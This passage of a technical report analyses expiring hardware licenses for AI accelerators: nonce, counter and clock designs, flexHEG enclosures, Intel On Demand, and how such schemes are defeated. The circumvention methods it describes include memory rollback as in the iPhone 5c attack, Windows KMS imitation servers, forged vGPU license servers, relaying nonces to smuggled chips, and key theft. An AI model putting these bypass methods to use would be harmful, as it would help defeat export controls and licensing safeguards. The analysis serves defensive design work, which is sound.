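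In Petrie's design, each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If some of these switches stop working, the chip produces wrong results, so the design is better suited to stopping a chip than to slowing it. The design works only if useful computation can't bypass the blocks, so Petrie proposes that auditors examine the chip's layout to confirm that every path for data and arithmetic passes through several of them.

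An ordinary controller on the chip could collect the nonces and deliver the licenses. It would need little protection, because each block verifies each license it receives. But the issuer would have to sign far more licenses than if each one covered a whole chip. In estimating how often a nonce might repeat by chance, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licenses per block per day. That is two billion signatures a day, compared with about 143,000 a day for weekly whole-chip licenses.

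The blocks would add surprisingly little to the chip. Petrie starts from a published circuit for ECDSA, the signature scheme that Sony misused on the PS3, which takes fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so for 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million

400 million / 80 billion = 0.5%

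The arithmetic is correct, but the result is a share of the chip's transistors, and Petrie presents it as a share of the chip's area. The two are equal only if transistors are packed as densely in these blocks as in the rest of the chip. The figure also leaves out the wiring and logic that carry nonces and licenses around the chip.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a secure block. The signature circuit uses nearly all of them, leaving about 4,000 for the random number generator, the counter, the switch and any protection against attack. Designers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that such protection takes a lot of space. Some of it guards against side channels, accidental leaks such as small changes in power consumption that let an attacker work out a secret. Some detects glitches, brief disturbances that can make a circuit skip a check.

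Ansari's point about side channels is weaker against Petrie's main design, because a block that checks signatures with a public key has no secret to leak. The point about glitches stands, since Petrie also suggests adding detectors, which would take up space. But even if protection made each block ten times as large, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of the transistors, and 1,000 blocks only 0.5%. Ansari's objection is a good reason to expect fewer blocks or a more expensive chip, but not to think the design is impossible.

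Petrie would mix alternative blocks with the main kind in case someone learns to forge signatures, and some of these alternatives do rely on secrets. One version uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the issuer a copy. For each monthly license, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the license must contain the bits at those positions.

An attacker who had seen 100 of these licenses would know at most half of the secret bits, and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in the next license. There are about 33 million possibilities, so if the block enforces a one-second wait between guesses, trying them all would take about a year. A correct guess would license one block for one month. An attacker with a good laboratory might instead read the secret bits out of the circuit.

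### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

A different approach is to put the checks in one heavily defended place. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes such a design, called flexHEG. A separate security processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect and block everything that goes in or out. A sealed enclosure surrounds the processor and the chip. If sensors detect someone breaking in, the device erases its secrets and permanently disables the AI chip, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

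To renew the license, the owner would have to install new firmware on the security processor regularly, perhaps every three months, or the processor would block the chip. A set number of authorized parties, such as governments, would have to sign each version. Every renewal would deliver the latest rules and security fixes, whereas Petrie's firmware design delivers only a new allowance. Because the security processor can examine the chip's computations, it could also require a current license only for those above a certain size.

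Forced updates worried the designers because a government could use them to impose ever more intrusive rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting any chip return to a permanently approved baseline firmware version, which might limit only how many chips can work together. This protects owners but weakens the expiry, because an owner who stopped renewing could still use the chips, though not in large clusters. A flaw in the baseline version could also be very hard to get rid of, much like a flaw in a boot ROM, because the authorities would have promised never to withdraw that version.

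How strong the enclosure must be depends on what it is for. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), visible signs of tampering are enough if the aim is to verify what an owner has already done. A restriction on future use, such as an expiring license, needs an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can get past the checks. A false alarm could destroy a lawful owner's chip, so Petrie and Aarne require that false alarms be rare.

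Ansari compares the enclosure with Petrie's scattered blocks. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but the processor inside becomes a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much routing all the AI chip's traffic through another processor would slow it. Ansari leans toward adapting the existing counters for domestic rules, where data-center operators cooperate, and toward enclosures for international agreements.

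FlexHEG hardware could be built into new chips or added to existing ones, perhaps in place of the network controller that connects a chip to others. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build it into all the leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. An added device would be faster to deploy but easier for an attacker to separate from the chip.

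They also describe a quicker option that uses Petrie's earlier idea of licensing by firmware. The issuer would renew a license only after auditors had received evidence that the owner was following the rules. The chip would check only whether it had a license, so it would not need to be programmed with the rules.

### What exists so far

Nobody appears to have built a complete system of license, meter and throttle for an AI chip. The flexHEG designers came closest to making hardware, reporting in August 2024 that work was under way on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power consumption from outside. The throttle that Ma and Forzani proposed in July 2026 existed only in simulation.

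In April 2026, Ansari graded 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Counting operations on the chip, hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing all received "requires R&D", the rating for mechanisms without working prototypes. Ansari gave the attestation that Nvidia already sells for cloud computing the better rating of "near-term", but would want more research before relying on it against a hostile state.

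Remote disablement received a second, political rating of "speculative", because many countries would object to a foreign power being able to switch off their computers, even if the engineering improved.

The ratings cover whole categories, but designs for hardware-enforced licensing vary greatly in difficulty. Petrie's firmware version needs no new circuits on a chip that already has the necessary security features. The main obstacle may be that only the manufacturer can sign new firmware, so outsiders cannot build and test this version on a real H100 without Nvidia's help.

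### Intel On Demand

Some companies already used operating licenses for hardware, as CNAS (2024) noted. Intel On Demand, offered on the fourth and fifth generations of Intel's Xeon server processors, put several of the pieces needed for an expiring license into real chips. These processors contained extra circuits for tasks such as moving data and balancing network traffic, which stayed off until the customer paid for them.

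Intel's (2022) technical documentation describes a system with much of what an AI chip would need. The processor accepted a license and turned on the matching feature. A meter kept a separate count for each feature, in one-second units by default, and a master counter tracked how long the processor had been on. The processor could also authenticate the records of its license state and meter through attestation.

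Most of Intel's pay-as-you-go chip licensing had nothing to do with expiry. Intel itself sold one-time unlocks, which let customers buy a feature outright, at the factory or later. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* describes the result as permanent. Customers could instead pay by use through companies such as HPE and Lenovo. The meter seems to have added up what the customer owed, like a household electricity meter, whereas the meter in Petrie's designs counts down to a shutoff.

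A customer without a license also kept a working processor and lacked only the extra features. Breaking the system therefore offered less gain than unlocking an AI chip that does nothing without a license, so its record would be weak evidence of how well a license on a whole chip would withstand a government's attempts to break it.

Intel appears to have dropped the product. Tom's Hardware reported that Intel archived the public repository for the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Xeon 6 processors don't have it. Customers had resented paying again to turn on circuits already inside a processor they owned.

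## How a chip can tell a new license from an old one

A digital signature shows who signed a license and that nobody has altered it, but it stays valid indefinitely. This doesn't matter for a one-time unlock. A customer who buys a permanent feature on an Intel processor gains nothing by presenting the license twice, and returning the processor to an earlier state could only lock the feature again. With an expiring license, an attacker who already holds a genuinely signed file only has to keep the chip from registering that time has passed or that the license has been used.

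The attacker can replay the old license by presenting it again, or roll back the chip's own records to an earlier state. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), a paper about cloud software, describes the data used in both attacks as "authentic yet stale".

*Offline Count-Limited Certificates* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2008) explains that software alone cannot tell a new license from an old one on a device with no outside contact. Suppose a computer's owner copies everything stored on it, uses a single-use certificate, and then restores the copy. The computer is now exactly as it was before, so no test it runs on itself can reveal the earlier use. It needs a part whose state nobody can reverse, such as a counter that only goes up.

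DRM companies faced this problem earlier. *How to Build a Trusted Database System on Untrusted Storage* (Maheshwari, Vingralek and Shapiro), written at the DRM company InterTrust, describes devices that keep a record of what the customer has paid for. A customer could save a copy of the record, buy some music and then put the old copy back, which would erase the charge. Signing the record doesn't prevent this, because the old copy also has a valid signature. Encrypting it doesn't help either, because the customer can restore the old copy without reading it.

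### The iPhone 5c experiment

In 2016 the FBI wanted to get into a terrorism suspect's locked iPhone 5c. Several experts suggested restoring the phone's memory after every few guesses at the passcode, but the FBI's director said this "doesn't work". In *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, Skorobogatov (2016) tested the method at the University of Cambridge on phones of the same model.

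The phone discourages guessing by making the user wait after five wrong passcodes, at first for seconds and eventually for an hour. The owner can also set it to erase everything after ten. But it kept its count of wrong guesses in a memory chip separate from the processor. Skorobogatov saved the contents of that chip and restored them after every six guesses, and the phone behaved as if nobody had guessed at all. Each round took about 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take:

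(10,000 / 6) × 90 = 150,000 seconds ≈ 42 hours

Preparing copies of the memory chip in advance would halve the time the attack takes. The parts cost less than $100. The attack worked because the phone accepted valid memory contents without checking that they were current. Skorobogatov did not break the phone's encryption or extract the secret key in its processor.

Wear on the memory chip was one limit. The chip could survive a few thousand rewrites, enough for a four-digit passcode, but a six-digit one would need more than 160,000. Wear would do little to protect an AI chip that recorded its used licenses in the same kind of memory, because the owner would need to restore the memory only once per license, or 260 times in five years of weekly licenses. Skorobogatov also proposed replacing the memory chip with a device that imitates it, which would avoid the wear and could make the attack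 routine in a data center.

The experiment would therefore defeat a license counter kept in ordinary rewritable memory, or a clock that relied on such memory to store the latest time it had shown. It would not defeat a counter made of fuses, which nobody can reset to an earlier value by rewriting memory, or a nonce that exists only inside the running chip.

### A trusted clock

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests, as one option, a license that lasts for a fixed amount of clock time. This requires a clock that the chip's owner cannot set back.

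Trial software that runs for 30 days and reads the date from the computer will keep working if the user keeps moving the computer's clock back. This trick works only on a clock that the owner can set, and it does not affect counters or nonces because they do not depend on the date.

Software companies responded by watching for clocks that moved backward. Thales' *How Sentinel LDK Protects Time-based Licenses With V-Clock* describes a commercial system that reads the computer's time at startup and then keeps its own running time. Microsoft's *Time Restrictions*, part of an older DRM system for Windows, let a publisher have a license deleted or disabled if the user set the clock back. The weak point is the data the software stores. When the customer has no separate hardware key, Thales stores the end date on the hard drive, which the owner can copy and restore.

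PlayReady, Microsoft's later DRM system, lets a device handle expiring licenses only if it has a trusted clock. Microsoft's *License and Policies* gives the example of a monthly video subscription, in which each payment brings a new license that expires a month later. *PlayReady Trusted Clocks* allows two kinds. A "secure clock" is tamper-resistant hardware that a trusted time service sets. An "anti-rollback clock" can get the time from any source, but the device periodically checks that the clock has advanced.

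The second kind is too weak for a governed accelerator. A clock that runs at a hundredth of the proper speed still advances, so a simple check of this kind would accept it, and a week's license would last almost two years. The secure clock is stronger, but the chip has to verify that each message from the time service is new. Otherwise the owner could replay last month's message, and the chip would use last month's date. The chip could prevent this by putting a nonce in its request to the time service, but then it would need the same two-way exchange as a nonce-based license.

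The clock also has to keep running while the chip has no power. Many PCs contain a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), whose clock users can set only forward, according to Arch Linux's *tpm2_setclock*. But tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock* shows that the clock counts only the time the TPM has been powered on. If an AI chip with such a clock sat unpowered in a smuggler's warehouse for six months, the clock would not count those months. A calendar clock would need a battery and protection against tampering. The *flex HEGs memo* calls for a real-time clock that is covered by the device's tamper detection and resistant to attacks on the clock.

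Clock precision is less of a problem. IETF's *RFC 9334*, an internet standards document on attestation, says that a system comparing timestamps must allow for the largest expected difference between its clocks. An error of several minutes would hardly matter to a license that lasts a week. The main drawbacks for the owner are the extra hardware, the risk that a dead battery stops a lawful chip, and the license time lost while a chip is idle or under repair.

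### A counter that only goes up

A counter lets the chip check the order of its licenses without knowing the date. In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, each license must have a higher number than any the chip has used before. O'Gara and colleagues describe a looser rule, under which the chip rejects any number lower than the last. Taken literally, that rule would let the owner reuse the latest license forever, because its number would equal the last one.

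The chip must keep the last number somewhere the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie rules out standard flash memory and notes that signing the record would not stop the owner from loading an old one. Petrie proposes eFuses instead, tiny fuses inside the chip, which the chip can burn but never restore. Chips already use a counter of this kind to block old firmware, so an attacker who could reset it could defeat the licensing system anyway.

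Fuses make a very inefficient counter. With 60 ordinary bits, a chip could count to more than a billion billion, because each bit can switch back and forth between 0 and 1. A fuse can change only once, so each new license must burn at least one, and 60 fuses allow 60 licenses. Over a five-year life, a chip would need:

| License period | Fuses needed |
|---|---|
| One month | 5 × 12 = 60 |
| One week | 5 × 52 = 260 |
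| One day | 5 × 365 = 1,825 |

Petrie guesses that existing chips have "maybe 10s or 100s" of unused fuse bits. If that is right, monthly licenses are plausible on many of these chips and weekly licenses on some, but daily licenses would need a chip designed for the purpose. Petrie proposes making each license larger so that the chip needs fewer.

Even this budget is optimistic, because it assumes that a chip uses each license fully. In the firmware design, a restart erases the remaining allowance, so a chip that restarts once a week would need a new license every week, even if each was meant to last a month. Its 60 fuses would be gone in 60 weeks. Firmware updates that advance the rollback counter might use up some of the same fuses. Once all the fuses had burned, the chip could accept no more licenses, and a lawful owner would have to replace it.

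A new chip could have far more fuses. In Petrie's 2025 design, thousands of small blocks each check for licenses. One alternative type of block has 2,000 antifuses, which work like fuses but start open and close permanently. That is more than enough to cover five years of daily licenses. This type of block can fail in another way, since writing to an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker may be able to disable that supply. The block would have to confirm that the antifuse had changed before allowing any work, or the same license would keep working.

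Rewritable counters are another option, although they wear out. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) warns that advancing a hardware counter continuously greatly shortens its life, and *CRISP* (2024) calls the counters in Intel processors impractical because of their limits on speed and use. But both works concern cloud software that may need to record changes constantly, whereas even daily licenses would advance a license counter only 1,825 times in five years.

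The difficulty is where to put a rewritable counter. If it is on a separate chip, the AI chip must be able to distinguish that chip from an imitation and a current reading from an old one. Some memory chips have replay-protected storage for this purpose, and *CRISP* uses it instead of the TPM and Intel counters because it lasts longer and responds faster. Without such protection, an attacker could restore an old copy of the counter, as Skorobogatov did with the iPhone's memory.

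In return for these complications, the owner can load several licenses in advance and run for months without contacting the issuer.

### A fresh random number for every request

With a nonce, the chip can reject an old license because that license contains the nonce from an earlier request. The chip doesn't need to know the date or keep a permanent record of past licenses.

Petrie first proposed this method in 2024 as a fallback for chips without enough secure memory, and made it the main method in 2025. Consumer DRM already uses it. Microsoft's *License Nonce* explains that a PlayReady device puts a random number in every license request and checks for that number in any license it will not store permanently. The check prevents an attacker from replaying such a license "over and over" to keep playing a film.

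The random number has to be long enough that the chip almost never repeats one. Petrie uses 128 bits, which allow about 3.4 × 10^38 values, and estimates the chance that a new nonce matches any license issued in the past five years. The estimate assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day. Petrie multiplies these to get 36 trillion licenses and a chance of about 10^-25, but the correct product is a tenth of that:

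1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10^12

(3.65 × 10^12) / (3.4 × 10^38) ≈ 10^-26

Petrie's figures would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, but the mistake makes no practical difference. An attacker who held all of those licenses and could make a block generate a billion nonces a second would still expect to wait about three billion years for a match. The chance that any two of the 3.65 trillion nonces are the same is higher, because there are so many pairs, but it is only about 2 × 10^-14.

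All of this depends on the numbers being random. Sony's signing software repeated a number that should have been new each time, and a chip could have a similar flaw. If a fault or an attacker's interference left only 20 of the 128 bits unpredictable, there would be only about a million possible nonces. An owner with 1,000 different saved licenses could then keep restarting the chip until one matched, which would happen roughly once in 1,000 restarts.

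Petrie would combine the output of several random number generators, so that the result stays unpredictable as long as one of them works and an attacker cannot make the others cancel out its output. The generators are small, and one published design needs only about 70 transistors. But they are hard to verify, so Petrie would also include some blocks that use a counter instead.

A nonce shows that the issuer signed the license after the chip asked for it, but not how long ago. A chip could receive its license and then sit idle but switched on for a month, and the license would still match the nonce. The chip therefore also needs a meter that limits how much it can do, and the nonce does not protect against an owner who tampers with that meter.

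The owner must exchange messages with the issuer for every renewal. The IETF describes a way to avoid individual requests, in which a central service broadcasts a new identifier at the start of each period. This might work if owners want their devices to receive the broadcast, but a hostile owner could block it, and the chip would keep treating the old identifier as current.

The round trip is harder for data centers that keep their computers off the internet for security. The counter method only requires bringing licenses in, while the nonce method also requires sending nonces out. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, though 1,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces would produce 16 kilobytes, and 10,000 blocks would produce 160. Petrie acknowledges that operators may worry about secret data leaving the same way. They would have difficulty ruling this out by inspection, because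 encrypted secrets, like nonces, look like random numbers.

### What a power cut does to the remaining allowance

Suppose a chip has a 30-day license and loses power on day 10. If the license carries a date and the chip's clock has a working battery, the owner loses only the time the outage lasts. When power returns, the chip reads the date and continues under the same license.

If the clock stops too, the chip has to obtain the correct time or estimate it. Microsoft's older DRM system gave a device that had lost its clock a grace period, during which it kept playing and estimated the time from the last value it trusted. The owner of a governed chip might repeatedly cut the power to restart such a grace period. A TPM is more cautious. In TPM code published by Android, the chip marks its clock as not safe if it starts up after losing power without an orderly shutdown.

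With Petrie's fuse counter, the owner loses the remaining 20 days, and the next license burns another fuse.

The chip could save the balance to ordinary memory together with the current counter value, and on restarting check that the saved value still matches the counter. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) uses this check to detect rollback in small connected devices. The counter has to advance every time the chip saves a new balance, because otherwise an older, larger balance would also pass the check. If the counter is made of fuses, the chip could save the balance only rarely.

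*Trust Management as a Service* uses fewer counter increments by advancing its counter once at startup and updating the saved record to match at an orderly shutdown. A power cut prevents that update, so the record no longer matches the counter. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes the general problem that a crash after the counter advances but before the result is saved looks exactly like a rollback attack. If a chip accepted the mismatch, owners could recover a spent allowance by pulling the plug, but if it rejected the mismatch, lawful owners would lose their allowance after every blackout.

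The nonce design is strict from the start. Although the chip burns no fuse, the owner loses the 20 days here too. The chip cannot work again until it has sent out new nonces and received new licenses. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that chips can keep working through a network failure, but this helps only chips that stay powered. After a storm that cut both power and communications, a data center would need a satellite link, or somebody would have to carry the nonces out and the licenses back on a storage device.

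## Who issues renewals, and how renewals are forged or wrongly obtained

A chip that checks nonces and signatures correctly will reject an old license, but it will accept any new one that carries the issuer's signature. An attacker who can get such signatures doesn't need to open the chip, reset its counter or change its firmware. Such an attacker instead targets the issuer's computers, keys and paperwork, which chip designers tend to leave to others. Petrie's 2025 paper, for example, treats how to decide which chips to authorize as out of scope.

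### From the chip to the issuer and back

Petrie's earlier firmware design shows roughly how a renewal could work. The owner collects the chips' device IDs and sends them to the regulator through a web portal or even by email, perhaps with the chips' location and purpose. If the regulator approves, it signs the licenses and sends them back. The manufacturer could distribute the licenses from its existing servers to spare the regulator the technical work. But Petrie thinks the manufacturer should probably not decide who gets a license, because it might approve questionable customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them.

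Delivery is the safest step. Someone who takes over the distribution server could stop a lawful data center by withholding its licenses, but can't make new ones without the regulator's private key.

The application is much weaker. A device ID is not secret, since the owner has to read it to apply. An email listing 1,000 device IDs proves only that the sender knows them, so the chips could be anywhere.

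Petrie's 2025 design has a less obvious weakness at the same step. Each nonce is a random number that doesn't identify the chip that produced it, so a company could obtain licenses for someone else's chips, a little like a household sharing its pay-TV subscription with the neighbors. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips in Malaysia and an accomplice has 1,000 smuggled ones in China. The accomplice sends over the smuggled chips' nonces, and the company submits them as its own, claiming that a power cut forced all its chips to restart. To the issuer, this would look like a data center with unreliable power. The issuer signs, and the licenses work in China because they match the nonces there.

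The chip could prevent this by signing its nonces with an attestation key, so that the issuer can tell which chip sent each request. That would put a secret back on the chip, but an attacker who extracted it still couldn't sign a license, although they could pass off one chip's requests as another's.

The remaining steps are deciding whether to approve the renewal and signing it. An attacker might bribe an official, break into the approval system or steal the private key. In two commercial systems that renew licenses automatically, attackers found it easier to replace the issuer.

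### Windows volume activation

Microsoft's Key Management Service (KMS) activates copies of Windows and Office that companies, universities and governments buy in bulk. The customer runs a KMS server on its own network and activates that server with Microsoft once. The customer's computers then renew with the local server without contacting Microsoft, which suits networks cut off from the internet.

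Each activation lasts 180 days. A computer tries to renew every seven days, so it normally has about 25 chances before its activation lapses. After a lapse, Windows keeps running but shows reminders and locks some settings.

To discourage home use, Microsoft designed the server to activate desktop computers only after at least 25 had contacted it. But each computer got the count from the server, so the safeguard worked only if the server was genuine.

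Microsoft had assumed that only its own software could produce a correct answer. The computer and the server authenticated their messages with secret keys that were the same in every copy of the software. People took the software apart, recovered the keys and wrote imitation servers that reported a high enough count and approved every request. An imitation server could run unattended for years, so the 180-day limit did not inconvenience its users.

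A signature over a fresh nonce would have stopped these servers if Microsoft alone had held the private key. But Microsoft would then have had to answer every renewal itself, which KMS was designed to avoid. If every customer's server had held the same private key, somebody would have extracted it. A reasonable compromise is to give each server its own private key and a Microsoft-signed certificate for the matching public key. An imitation server would then need a real customer's key, and Microsoft could cancel that customer's certificate. A government that let data centers run their own license servers, to keep the chips off the internet, would need a similar system of keys and certificates.

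Another method, KMS38, used no server. It exploited a Windows feature that carries an activation over when a computer upgrades, and it left the computer activated until January 2038, the latest date that a common 32-bit time format can hold. Microsoft's updates to Windows 11 in October and November 2025 removed the support that KMS38 relied on, but they did not stop people from using imitation servers.

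KMS38 worked because Windows trusted a record on the owner's computer of how long the activation should last. Signing renewals would not have prevented this, because Windows never received a forged renewal. An AI chip would have the same weakness if it stored its usage allowance in memory that the owner could rewrite.

### Nvidia's leases for shared GPUs

Nvidia already leases licenses for its vGPU software, which runs on its data-center GPUs and divides one GPU among several virtual machines (simulated computers). Each virtual machine leases a license from a server that Nvidia or the customer operates. By default the lease lasts one day, and the driver (the software that operates the GPU) tries to renew it several times before it runs out.

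A virtual machine without a license starts at full performance, but after 20 minutes the driver limits the display to 15 frames a second, and after 24 hours to three. The driver also restricts the GPU's resources, so some programs stop working properly. This is a throttle as in the RAND scheme, with a grace period. But the restriction is in the driver and applies only to customers who share a GPU in this way, and the GPU itself needs no license.

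Imitation servers worked against Nvidia's licensing too, although it used public-key cryptography and didn't need a secret shared by every copy. The customer gave each virtual machine a configuration file that contained the license server's address and public key. Older drivers accepted that public key without checking that Nvidia had approved it. An imitation server could therefore generate its own key pair, put the public key in the file and sign valid leases with the private key.

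A signature over a fresh nonce would therefore not have helped by itself, because the driver would have checked it against the wrong public key. Petrie's designs put the issuer's public key in signed firmware or in the circuit, where the owner can't replace it.

Nvidia seems to have made a similar repair in 2025. Developers of one imitation server report that drivers from version 18 onward require certificates that lead back to Nvidia, and that their server now works only if the user also modifies the driver's licensing program. Customers can still alter this check because they control the virtual machine and its software. Secure boot is supposed to prevent such changes on a governed accelerator.

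### Theft of the issuer's key

If chips accept only signatures that match the issuer's public key, an imitation license server needs the issuer's private key to work. A thief who had that key could set up a server beside the smuggled chips and answer every nonce automatically, so the chips would always receive the renewals they requested. Petrie acknowledges that this would "completely bypass the off-switch mechanism". If the thief published the key, as happened with the PS3 and HDCP, every chip owner could do the same.

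The issuer might not notice forged licenses for a long time, because they go straight to the chips without passing through the issuer's systems. To the issuer, a chip that has stopped requesting licenses looks the same as one that is broken or in storage.

Petrie also considers an attacker who gets the private key without breaking into a building, by working it out from the public key, potentially with a quantum computer. Petrie therefore recommends using several signature schemes on each chip, some of them designed to resist quantum computers.

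The firmware design has a second key to protect, which the manufacturer uses to sign firmware. Someone who stole it could sign firmware with no license check. Petrie points out that an attacker could also persuade an employee of the manufacturer to insert a backdoor or sign a modified version. In the 2025 design, stealing the firmware key would not let an attacker bypass the blocks, because each block checks licenses in its own circuit.

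#### Keeping the key in special hardware

Petrie (2025) recommends signing licenses with hardware security modules, hardened devices that store the private key and never release it. An ordinary computer sends the module a license and receives the signature.

Such a device would be in constant use, so the issuer could not simply lock it in a vault. Weekly licenses for a million chips would require between one and two signatures a second. Petrie's scattered blocks would need two billion a day, or about 23,000 a second. No person could review each license at that rate, so the device would have to sign whatever the approval system sent it. An intruder who took over the approval system could obtain as many signatures as the device could produce.

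Even so, the hardware module can greatly shorten how long the damage lasts. An intruder who copies the key can sign licenses for as long as chips accept that key. An intruder who can only use the key inside the module can't sign any more once the issuer regains control, and the licenses already signed will expire.

How quickly the intruder's licenses run out depends on the design. In the firmware version, the intruder could stockpile years of licenses with rising serial numbers. The nonce design makes this much harder, because each license works only with a nonce that a running chip has already produced. The chip should also limit how much work one license permits. Otherwise the intruder could sign one license for an enormous amount of work, and a chip that stayed on would never need another.

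A hardware module also doesn't protect against mistakes in the signing itself, such as Sony's repeated random number.

#### Requiring several signers

Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each license, or a fixed fraction of them, such as two out of three. A thief with only one key then couldn't forge a license. A two-out-of-three rule would also let the chips keep running if one signer lost its key or refused to cooperate, which would matter under a treaty between rival governments.

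As an illustration, suppose each of three keys has a 5% chance of being stolen during the life of the chips, and the thefts are independent. The chance that a thief gets at least two is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The weak point is the assumption that the three regulators are independent. If they all buy the same model of hardware module, or hire the same contractor to run it, one flaw could expose all three keys. If two of them automatically sign whatever the first approves, an intruder needs to deceive only the first. The extra signers protect well against a stolen key, but they protect against a wrongful approval only if they examine the applications themselves.

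#### Separate keys for each batch

Petrie's third proposal is to give different batches of chips different keys, so that a stolen key would unlock only one batch. If a million chips used 100 keys, each key would cover 10,000 chips. That is also the number of chips the design is supposed to keep out of unauthorized hands, so the batches would have to be much smaller. An issuer that kept all the private keys in one place could still lose them all at once.

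This proposal fits badly with Petrie's main design, which puts the public key in mask ROM, a memory whose contents the factory prints onto every chip using templates called masks. Chips made with the same masks have the same key, so giving each batch a new key would mean changing at least one mask each time. The manufacturer could instead write the key into antifuses after production, but Petrie prefers mask ROM because it reduces the chance that someone writes the wrong key, by accident or on purpose.

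#### Replacing a stolen key

Nobody can change a key in mask ROM after the chip leaves the factory, but a manufacturer could put several public keys on the chip and retire one by burning a fuse. The H100 already has something similar for its firmware. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief, which lists "key revocation" among its security features.

However, the chip has to receive the instruction to retire a key. Lawful owners would pass the instruction on and switch to the new key, but someone using the stolen key to run smuggled chips would withhold it, just as owners of hacked consoles avoided Sony's updates.

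The chip could retire each key automatically after a set number of licenses. The issuer could keep the private keys for later periods offline until they were needed, and a stolen key would then expire like a license. The chip would have to keep a permanent count of the licenses it had used, which the nonce design does not otherwise require.

An issuer must also avoid losing its keys. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips that depend on them would stop working permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several distant places, though each backup must also be guarded.

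The blocks that use no cryptography make the issuer's job harder still, because it has to guard a copy of each one's 10,000 secret bits, or 1,250 bytes. If a million chips had 1,000 such blocks each, the copies would take up:

1,250 × 1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1.25 × 10^12 bytes

That is 1.25 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. A thief who copied it could license all of those blocks, and the issuer couldn't change the secrets because the manufacturer burned them in permanently. The thief would still need valid signatures for the other blocks on each chip.

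### Genuine licenses for the wrong chips

A smuggler could obtain a license without any keys by lying on the application. The shell company in Malaysia that CNAS described, which ordered 2,400 AI chips, could presumably have applied for licenses too. Smuggling of this kind continues. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled. Lawmakers were particularly concerned about intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

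Renewal forces the smuggler to keep lying, but this may take little effort. With weekly licenses, 2,400 chips would need about 125,000 licenses a year. A short program could submit all the applications with the same false claim that the chips are still in Malaysia. Petrie's fallback design lets the regulator immediately sign requests for chips it has already authorized. Unless the issuer checks something new before renewing, the smuggler has to deceive it only once.

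An inspection is one such check. If a tenth of a company's chips have gone and an inspector examines 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The time between inspections then matters more than the license period. If inspectors come once a year, smuggled chips with weekly licenses could run for up to a year and a week. Shortening the license period to a day would cut that by only six days.

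Inspections would still be more effective with expiring licenses than they are now, because chips found missing would stop working within about a week, unless their owner had saved up licenses.

### Checking location before renewing

Governments can't send inspectors to every data center each week, so an issuer might instead require the chip to provide evidence of its location. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could be combined with deactivating chips found in a country under export controls. They argue that this might let companies keep selling to third countries that a worried government would otherwise cut off.

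The best-known method measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometers a second, so if the exchange takes t seconds:

distance ≤ 300,000 × t / 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of it. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, would need at least 30 milliseconds. Light travels about a third slower in optical fiber, so the practical limits are tighter. The chip also has to sign quickly, because each millisecond it spends on the signature adds 150 kilometers to the possible distance.

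An owner can delay a chip's answer to make the chip seem farther away than it is, but can't make it seem nearer. Using a computer in Malaysia to forward the messages to a chip in China wouldn't work, because the detour takes time. The owner would have to copy the chip's attestation key to a device in Malaysia. A smuggler with 2,400 chips would have to do this 2,400 times, provided every chip has its own key and nobody finds an easy way to read them all.

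The issuer could renew a license only if the chip responds quickly enough. A smuggled chip would fail this test, but so would a lawful chip on a slow network, so the issuer would have to decide whether to refuse the renewal or send someone to inspect the chip.

The test also conflicts with a main attraction of these licenses, that a chip can stay offline. A server can't time a nonce that someone carries out on a memory stick. Data centers without an internet connection would need inspections or a trusted timing device inside the building.

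Someone could also move a chip after it passes the location test. The firmware design is vulnerable to this because unused licenses can travel with the chip and let it run at its destination. In the nonce design, unplugging the chip for shipping erases its allowance, so it would have to pass a new location test after it arrives.

An issuer can't tell who is using a chip from its location. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and control them from home, another concern that Mollman reported. Every chip would be where its owner said it was, but the issuer would also need to know about the owner's customers.

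### What Nvidia and Congress are asking for

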